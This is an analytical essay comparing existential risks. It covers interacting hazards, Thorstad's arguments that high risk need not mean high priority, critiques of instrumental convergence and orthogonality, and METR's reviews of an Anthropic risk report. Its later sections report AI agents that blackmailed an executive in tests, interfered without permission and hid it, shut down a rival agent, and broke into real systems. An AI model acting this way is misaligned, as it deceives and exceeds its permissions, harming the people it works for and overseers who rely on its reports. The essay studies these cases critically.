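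The review is better evidence of gaps in research on particular subjects. Many ecologists study damaged ecosystems, but few papers are about whether ecosystem collapse could cause a global catastrophe. Researchers might learn more from another paper on that question than from another on a well-studied AI scenario.

The AI literature also has sceptics. Jehn and colleagues cite three works that dispute the arguments for existential risk from AI and argue for focusing on other dangers instead, such as biotechnology or nuclear weapons. They also cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argued in 2015 that Bostrom and the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had confused what was possible with what was likely.

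### When hazards interact

Most rankings depend on the assumption that analysts can study each hazard separately and then compare the results. Critics who study *systemic risk*, the danger that one failure will spread through connected systems, think this assumption is wrong. In a 2025 paper, for example, Arnscheidt and colleagues, including Kemp and Anders Sandberg, trace much of the danger to the global system itself. Sandberg also worked on the 2008 survey that ranked AI joint first among extinction risks, so this view is not confined to people who think AI is overrated.

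Cremer and Kemp recommend a method from climate science that divides risk into four parts. A *hazard* is the event that could do harm, *exposure* is who or what lies in its path, and *vulnerability* is how easily it hurts them. *Response* covers the harm that people's own reactions can cause. They give the example of cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles high into the atmosphere. This might not be catastrophic by itself, but temperatures would rise very quickly if a nuclear war or volcanic eruption stopped the spraying for long enough.

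An invented example shows how AI could take part in such a chain.

| What happens | Why the damage grows |
|---|---|
| Criminals use AI agents to shut down the software that runs several major ports | Many ports depend on the same few programs |
| Grain ships cannot unload after a poor harvest | Importing countries have small reserves |
| Exporting countries ban grain sales to protect their own people | Prices rise, so other exporters do the same |
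| Food riots bring down a government, and two nuclear-armed neighbours back rival successors | Fake videos made with AI convince each side that the other is about to attack |
| Governments busy with the crisis stop enforcing their rules on AI | Criminals get more capable systems and attack again |

The attack and the poor harvest are hazards, and countries that import grain are exposed to them. Shared software and small reserves make those countries vulnerable. The export bans are a response that makes the shortage worse. The last step leads back to the first, so the danger can keep growing without a new outside shock.

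Suppose the chance of the attack is 20%, and the chance of a poor harvest at the same time is 10%. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 2%. Suppose also that neither causes a global catastrophe alone, but that together they have a 5% chance of doing so. The risk of catastrophe from this chain is then 0.1%, and preventing either the attack or the poor harvest would remove all of it. A ranking that counted the full 0.1% under both AI and food would count the same catastrophe twice, but counting it under only one would make the other look harmless.

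### AI as a risk factor and as slow erosion

The AI system in the port example is a risk factor because it makes an existing danger worse. It does not seek power or pursue a goal of its own. Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen took this view of AI in 2022. According to Jehn and colleagues' summary, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that the AI of that time did not pose an existential risk by itself but could weaken cybersecurity and increase political tension, which could in turn raise the risk from pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and more advanced AI. RAND made a similar argument about AI as an amplifier in its chapter on AI two years later.

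Analysts who rank today's AI separately from more advanced AI may underestimate the value of work on today's systems. If these systems make countries trust one another less, those countries may find it harder to agree on safety rules for future systems. Work on today's AI would then also reduce the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* risk involves a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An *accumulative* risk, as Jehn and colleagues describe it, builds up as AI gradually adds threats and weaknesses throughout society until they lead to an irreversible collapse. AI might, for example, make elections less trustworthy, banks easier to attack and governments dependent on systems they don't understand. None of these would end civilisation, but they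 might leave society unable to survive a war or financial crisis that it could otherwise withstand.

Many estimates in other studies would miss a collapse of this kind. A slow decline might never meet the forecasting tournament's five-year limit, for example. Even if it did, forecasters might blame the war at the end instead of the AI that had weakened society beforehand. On this view, AI's share of the risk could be larger than the published rankings suggest.

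An accumulative catastrophe would also call for different preparations than a sudden takeover. Aligning a superintelligence would do little to stop people from using ordinary AI for fraud or propaganda, whereas better security and competent regulators could limit the damage at every stage. A gradual decline would give people more warning, but each harm might seem too small to justify strong action.

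Cremer and Kemp's objection to takeover scenarios also applies to accumulative risk. Smaller harms from AI are easy to observe, but nobody has seen them add up to a permanent global collapse. Societies also repair some of the damage as it occurs. After an attack on one port, others might replace their software. Kasirzadeh's distinction shows that a takeover is not the only route to an existential catastrophe, but it does not include an estimate of how likely the slower route is.

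### Budgets still have to be divided

Funders who accept that hazards interact still have limited money. A donor who refuses to rank anything will still fund some projects and turn others down, with less explanation of why. Avital Balwit's *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, which answers related criticisms by the philosopher Émile Torres, describes the trade-offs in setting priorities as difficult and often painful.

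Cremer and Kemp do not reject ranking altogether. They say researchers should keep studying hazards, and they call for a way of setting priorities that relies more on evidence and that others can repeat. Instead of asking whether something "is an existential risk", they would ask how much it raises the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world. The answers would be quantities, which analysts could rank.

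Kemp's position in 2025 was similar. In a review, Jehn, Kemp and seven colleagues complain that policymakers lack a standard framework for comparing and prioritising risks. They suggest that methods from climate research could improve the analysis of AI, and want researchers on different hazards to work together more. The review may not express everything Kemp thinks, but he put his name to a call for better comparisons and more research on neglected hazards, not for cuts to work on AI.

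One solution is to rank protective measures instead of hazards. In the port example, suppose that spending $2 billion on secure software would halve the chance of the attack, cutting the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. Suppose also that a $200 million agreement to keep grain moving in a crisis would halve the chance that the two hazards together lead to catastrophe. The agreement would reduce the risk by the same amount for a tenth of the money. A funder who first divided the budget between AI and food might never compare the two measures.

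Measures like these are hard to assess because each step in the causal chain adds another uncertain number. A grain agreement, for example, might fail in the very crisis governments signed it for. Estimates for whole systems could therefore be less reliable than the single-hazard estimates critics want to replace, even if they are more realistic.

A ranking of this kind could still give AI a large share of the budget. A misaligned superintelligence might be able to take control without a poor harvest or a fragile grain market, and trade agreements would not make it safe. Preventing a takeover would require work on AI itself, and how much to spend on that work would still depend on how likely a takeover is.

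## Thorstad's argument that a high risk need not be a high priority

Cremer and Kemp doubt that AI is as dangerous as the existential-risk field believes. The philosopher David Thorstad first asked whether a high risk deserves a high priority. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he accepts estimates like Ord's for the sake of argument, but argues that the higher existential risk is, the less good people may do by reducing it, because a world that dangerous would probably not last long anyway. In 2026 he also challenged a leading argument that AI is dangerous.

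### The value of the future if risk stays constant

Thorstad starts with a simple model from Ord. In this model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and the chance of an existential catastrophe is the same in every century, r. Every such catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.

The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving this century and the next is (1 − r)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Adding up the expected value of all these centuries gives:

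value of the future = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk is 20% per century, a little above Ord's 1 in 6, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, compared with 49 centuries if the risk is 2%.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The benefit follows in three steps:

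1. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving this century rises by fr.
2. Surviving this century is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r) ÷ r for everything after it, which adds up to v ÷ r.
3. The benefit is therefore fr × (v ÷ r) = fv.

The risk r cancels out. The next table shows why, for a cut of one-tenth.

| | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% per century |
|---|---|---|
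| This century's risk after the cut | 18% | 1.8% |
| Rise in the chance of survival | 2 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |
| Value of surviving this century | 5v | 50v |
| Benefit of the cut | 0.1v | 0.1v |

In the more dangerous world, the cut removes ten times as much risk but protects a future worth a tenth as much. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only v, the value of one more century.

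The result is worse for people who think risk is high if they measure reductions in percentage points instead of as fractions of the risk. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20%, but 0.5v when it is 2%.

Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives is based on people staying on Earth for a billion years, or ten million centuries. Anyone who expects a 20% risk in every century can't also expect a future that long. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad argues that correcting three common mistakes in such calculations greatly reduces the value of preventing extinction.

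### How low is the reward?

The reward is low only compared with the enormous figures that longtermists often use. With 8 billion people alive, 0.1v is ten years of life for everyone, or about a billion lives of 80 years.

Shulman and Thornley propose a programme that would cost up to $400 billion and reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. In Thorstad's simple model, if the risk is 20% per century, that reduction is worth 0.005v, or 50 million lives at about $8,000 each. If the risk is 2%, the same reduction is worth ten times as much, and the cost falls to about $800 per life. Denkenberger and colleagues cite GiveWell estimates of $900 to $7,000 per life for global health programmes. Shulman and Thornley's programme would therefore do slightly less good per dollar than global health if the risk is 20%, and slightly more if it is 2%.

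Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today, as Shulman and Thornley argue. He disputes the claim that such work is astronomically more valuable than reducing poverty or disease.

Thorstad's model doesn't change how AI, pandemics and nuclear war rank against each other, because a percentage point of extinction risk has the same value whichever of them it comes from. It mainly affects how all three compare with causes such as global health, and with disasters that would kill many people but leave survivors.

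### Richer futures and longer-lasting protection

Future centuries might be more valuable than this one, because more people could be alive and their lives could be better. *High risk, low reward* also gives results for the case where each century is worth more than the last. With linear growth, the tenth century from now is worth 10 times as much as this one. With quadratic growth it is worth 100 times as much, and with cubic growth 1,000 times. Cubic growth might happen if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed.

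| Benefit of cutting this century's risk by a tenth | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear growth | 0.5v | 5v |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5v | 495v |
| Cubic growth | 60.5v | about 73,500v |

If later centuries are more valuable, preventing a catastrophe is worth more, but the increase is much larger when the risk is low. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity will probably not survive to reach the most valuable ones.

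Exponential growth could make the value of the future infinite if it outpaced the risk. Thorstad considers endless exponential growth implausible. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass $10<sup>100</sup> within 11,000 years.

People might also reduce the risk in later centuries, for example by founding institutions that last. But with a constant 20% risk and no growth, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century would still be worth only about 0.56v, while cutting it by nine tenths would be worth 45v.

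### How a time of perils changes the result

Thorstad thinks the best way to defend the claim that prevention is highly valuable is to drop the assumption that risk stays constant. If humanity is in the time of perils that Ord expects, surviving this century gives people a chance at a very long future.

Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and the next, then falls to 0.1% per century. The safe period would be worth 999v. The benefit of cutting this century's risk by a tenth is:

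- chance of reaching the safe period before the cut: 80% × 80% = 64%
- chance after the cut: 82% × 80% = 65.6%
- benefit from the safe period: 1.6 percentage points × 999v = about 16v

The cut also adds about 0.04v during the two dangerous centuries. The total is 160 times as much as the same cut is worth when the risk never falls. (A late draft of the paper gives 160 centuries for this case in its text, but its formula and table give 16. The larger figure belongs to a later risk of 0.01%.)

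For a dangerous period of N centuries, the general formula is:

benefit = fv[1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>] + fr(1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> × value of the safe period

The second part is much larger than the first if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The next table applies the formula to both starting risks, assuming the risk later falls to 0.1%.

| Length of the dangerous period | Current risk of 20% | Current risk of 2% |
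|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 16v | 2v |
| 10 centuries | 2.8v | 1.7v |
| 20 centuries | 0.4v | 1.4v |
| Forever | 0.1v | 0.1v |

If the dangerous period is short, a higher risk makes prevention more valuable, as most people would expect. If the period lasts 20 centuries, the effect reverses, because at a risk of 20% per century humanity has about a 1% chance of surviving to the end.

Thorstad illustrates the argument with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. Staying alive is worth a great effort if the danger lasts a weekend. But if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

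### Why risk might fall

People who think existential risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will probably be more powerful still, so Thorstad thinks they need to explain why the danger would fall instead of rising. He examines three explanations.

One is that humanity will become wiser, which Ord hopes will happen as civilisation learns virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that Ord gives few details about how this would happen or how much it would help. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to act for everyone, it would consider 20 times as many people. That might make reducing existential risk 20 times as important to its government, but the risk would have to fall 200-fold to get from 20% to 0.1%. The comparison is only suggestive, since a government that cared 20 times as much might reduce the risk by more or less than a factor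 of 20.

Another explanation comes from a 2020 economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils. But the danger in the model comes from consumption, not from technology as it does with AI and engineered pathogens. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth could push one towards it. And the model's results depend on society spending the right amount on safety, although each country would rather let others pay.

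The last explanation is that people will settle other planets, so no single disaster can kill everyone. This would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural hazards at only about 1 in 10,000 this century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a superintelligence that already controlled Earth.

These objections show that nobody has made a strong case that risk will fall, but they leave open the possibility that it will, and even a small chance of that can greatly raise the value of reducing risk now. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the two-century time of perils described above, and a 90% chance to a constant 20% risk. On average, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.7v, or 17 times as much as it would be if the risk were certain to stay constant. Thorstad's conclusion therefore requires considerable confidence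 that the danger will last.

### AI as the danger and as the way out

AI is the largest risk in Ord's table, so it is the main reason for thinking the present is dangerous. But some people also expect safe, advanced AI to end the danger. Bostrom suggested in 2014 that such AI could put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every existential risk.

If AI did this soon, the dangerous period could end within this century. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would then be worth about 20v, more than in the two-century example. Someone who expects AI either to destroy humanity or to make it safe within a few decades can therefore consistently believe that the risk is high and that reducing it is extremely valuable. But anyone who thinks AI will be dangerous without bringing lasting safety needs another reason to think the risk will fall.

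Thorstad mentions Bostrom's suggestion in a footnote and sets it aside, because it raises too many questions about AI to answer in the same paper. This leaves a large gap in his case, since many of the people he criticises have AI in mind when they predict that the danger will pass. His 2025 paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* is relevant both to the threat from AI and to the protection it might offer. If AI does not quickly become far more capable than people, it is less likely to take over this century, but also less likely to protect humanity from other dangers.

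A supporter of Bostrom's view could reply that any system powerful enough to defeat all of humanity should also be able to stop a pandemic or a war. But protection is harder in one respect, because a protective AI would have to prevent every catastrophe for thousands of centuries, while a hostile one might need to succeed only once. A single entity with that much control could also become the permanent, repressive world government that Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe.

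### Would AI systems seek power?

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. Ord relied on it when he argued that an AI pursuing its own goal would try to stop people from interfering. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad argues that defenders of the claim have not established a version strong enough to predict catastrophe.

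Thorstad takes the argument that AI will take over from Carlsmith. In this argument, people will be able to build powerful AI agents by 2070 and will have strong incentives to do so. Safe agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look useful. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people, and the problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power, which would be an existential catastrophe.

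Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Thorstad calls this *catastrophic goal pursuit*.

The argument for takeover requires catastrophic goal pursuit, but much of the support is for the weaker claims. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI might find power useful but be unwilling to disempower humanity to get it.

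An AI can be misaligned without being dangerous, for example if it cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Researchers have documented many cases in which a system learned the wrong goal. One AI was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. Thorstad notes that many of these systems were very simple and that none learned a goal close to controlling humanity.

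Thorstad expects language models to do better because they understand much about human values. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood the problem, but weak evidence about what an AI agent would do during a long task with real tools.

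### The mathematical argument

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support instrumental convergence with a theorem. Suppose an AI can shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it reach any of three other states. If someone assigns four different rewards to the four states at random, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the possible arrangements, and staying on is better in the rest. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that keeping more options open tends to be better under most ways of rearranging the rewards.

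Thorstad makes three objections, one of which is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as seeking control of the world. In the theorem, power means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an AI that wanted to save whales would seek that kind of power too.

He also thinks the result is easy to reverse. Developers could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the AI only counts sheep. The theorem would then imply that most agents prefer to enter that network and stay. If that prediction is right, the danger has an easy solution. If it is wrong because a capable AI would see that the harmless states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

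Thorstad's last objection is that developers don't choose rewards at random. He would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her, and listing the many other ways to harm her doesn't make him more likely to choose one. Similarly, training makes some goals much more likely than others.

These are strong objections to using the theorem as a forecast, but they don't settle what training will produce, which is an empirical question. Thorstad's standard is also stricter than an estimate like Ord's requires. Catastrophic goal pursuit is a claim about what many agents are likely to do, but a takeover might need only one sufficiently powerful system or group of systems. A 10% risk could be realistic even if most AI systems never sought control.

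Thorstad argues that doubts about AI risk weaken the longtermist case for putting existential risk first, because many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk of this century. He concludes that these doubts may make it relatively more attractive to work on poverty, global health, climate change or the immediate harms of AI.

### Two meanings of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object to a different part of the case for AI risk. They reconstruct the case as having two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is the *orthogonality thesis*, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

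Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A system that escapes human control would need general intelligence, like a person's but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. A person brought up to do nothing but count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up, and a system with general intelligence should be able to do the same. A chess program cannot question its goal, but it also knows nothing about the world beyond the board.

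The two premises therefore need more support before anyone can combine them. But a system could question its goals and still keep them, as many people do. Current AI agents also fit neither category well, because they can write software, browse the web and discuss ethics while pursuing a task that someone else gave them.

Jehn and colleagues' review lists Müller and Cannon among writers who would rather focus on other dangers. But Müller and Cannon conclude only that the standard argument for existential risk from AI fails. They say AI could still do "very significant damage" if people design or use it badly.

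The review also lists a 2015 paper by Milan Ćirković, who edited the 2008 book with Bostrom. Ćirković recommends giving more priority to traditional risks such as misused biotechnology, nuclear winter and supervolcanoes. He argues that the dangers of AI make it less likely that humanity is living in a computer simulation, which makes ordinary physical threats more important. That argument depends on AI being dangerous, so it doesn't support the view that AI risk is overrated.

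### How AI systems behaved in 2025 and 2026

Developers now have much better evidence than a chatbot's answers to hypothetical questions. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 16 models working as agents in fictional companies. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few alternatives, so the figure does not show how often it would do this in ordinary use.

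Several later Claude models never attempted blackmail in the same test, although Anthropic warned that they might have learned about the test beforehand. In one simulated research task from a 2026 follow-up study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. ITmedia, a Japanese technology news site, describes an Anthropic experiment in which several AI agents competed in the same workspace and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

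Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

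These cases weaken Thorstad's reply about language models because they show that models that can explain why an action is wrong sometimes do it anyway when it helps with their task. But the cases mostly support his second claim, that AI agents may pursue power or access, rather than the claim of catastrophic goal pursuit. The Claude models acted to complete a test, and nothing suggests that their actions were aimed at lasting control over anyone.

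Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, makes a similar distinction but is much more worried. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. He says the main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take full control. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He also warns that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating.

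Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* interprets the same incident differently. It finds little evidence that the agents were acting of their own volition, but accepts that software can do terrible damage without a will. Its doubt about volition is a fair warning against reading human motives into AI behaviour. It does less to settle the risk of takeover, because a system could learn to resist control as a way of completing tasks, whether or not it had a will.

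### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. It had called the risk "very low" in February. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the new judgement in October.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

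The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, the finding is weak evidence about the risk from more capable models. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR also found that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic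 withheld the most important data behind that estimate, so outsiders cannot check it.

Better tests might not settle the matter soon. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has an established way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment test because it was trained to pass that test. Anthropic's report lists related limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their behaviour may change suddenly as they grow more capable.

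### How far this evidence bears on extinction

The incidents are what one would expect if capable AI systems would eventually try to take control, but they are also fairly likely if AI systems will go on breaking rules to finish their tasks without ever trying to take control. They should therefore change an estimate only moderately. Suppose someone starts with a 5% chance that highly capable AI would seek permanent control, and thinks the behaviour seen in 2025 and 2026 is three times as likely if that is true as if it is false. Their estimate should rise to about 14%.

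That figure is not the chance of extinction, because an AI that sought control might fail, or might succeed and keep people alive. None of the incidents tested either possibility, so the evidence is much more relevant to whether developers can control their systems than to whether humanity would survive if they couldn't.

The lack of direct evidence about extinction doesn't by itself move AI down the ranking. Even if Ord's 10% estimate fell to 2%, AI would still be far above nuclear war in his table. Thorstad's objections to instrumental convergence are a good reason to lower the estimate, though he gives no number, and the behaviour of recent AI agents is a reason to raise it.

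A lower estimate of AI risk would also make other work on existential risk more valuable in Thorstad's simple model. If Ord's AI risk disappeared from every century, the total risk would fall from about 18% to 9% per century. Humanity could then expect a longer future, so removing one percentage point of risk from engineered pandemics would be worth about twice as much.
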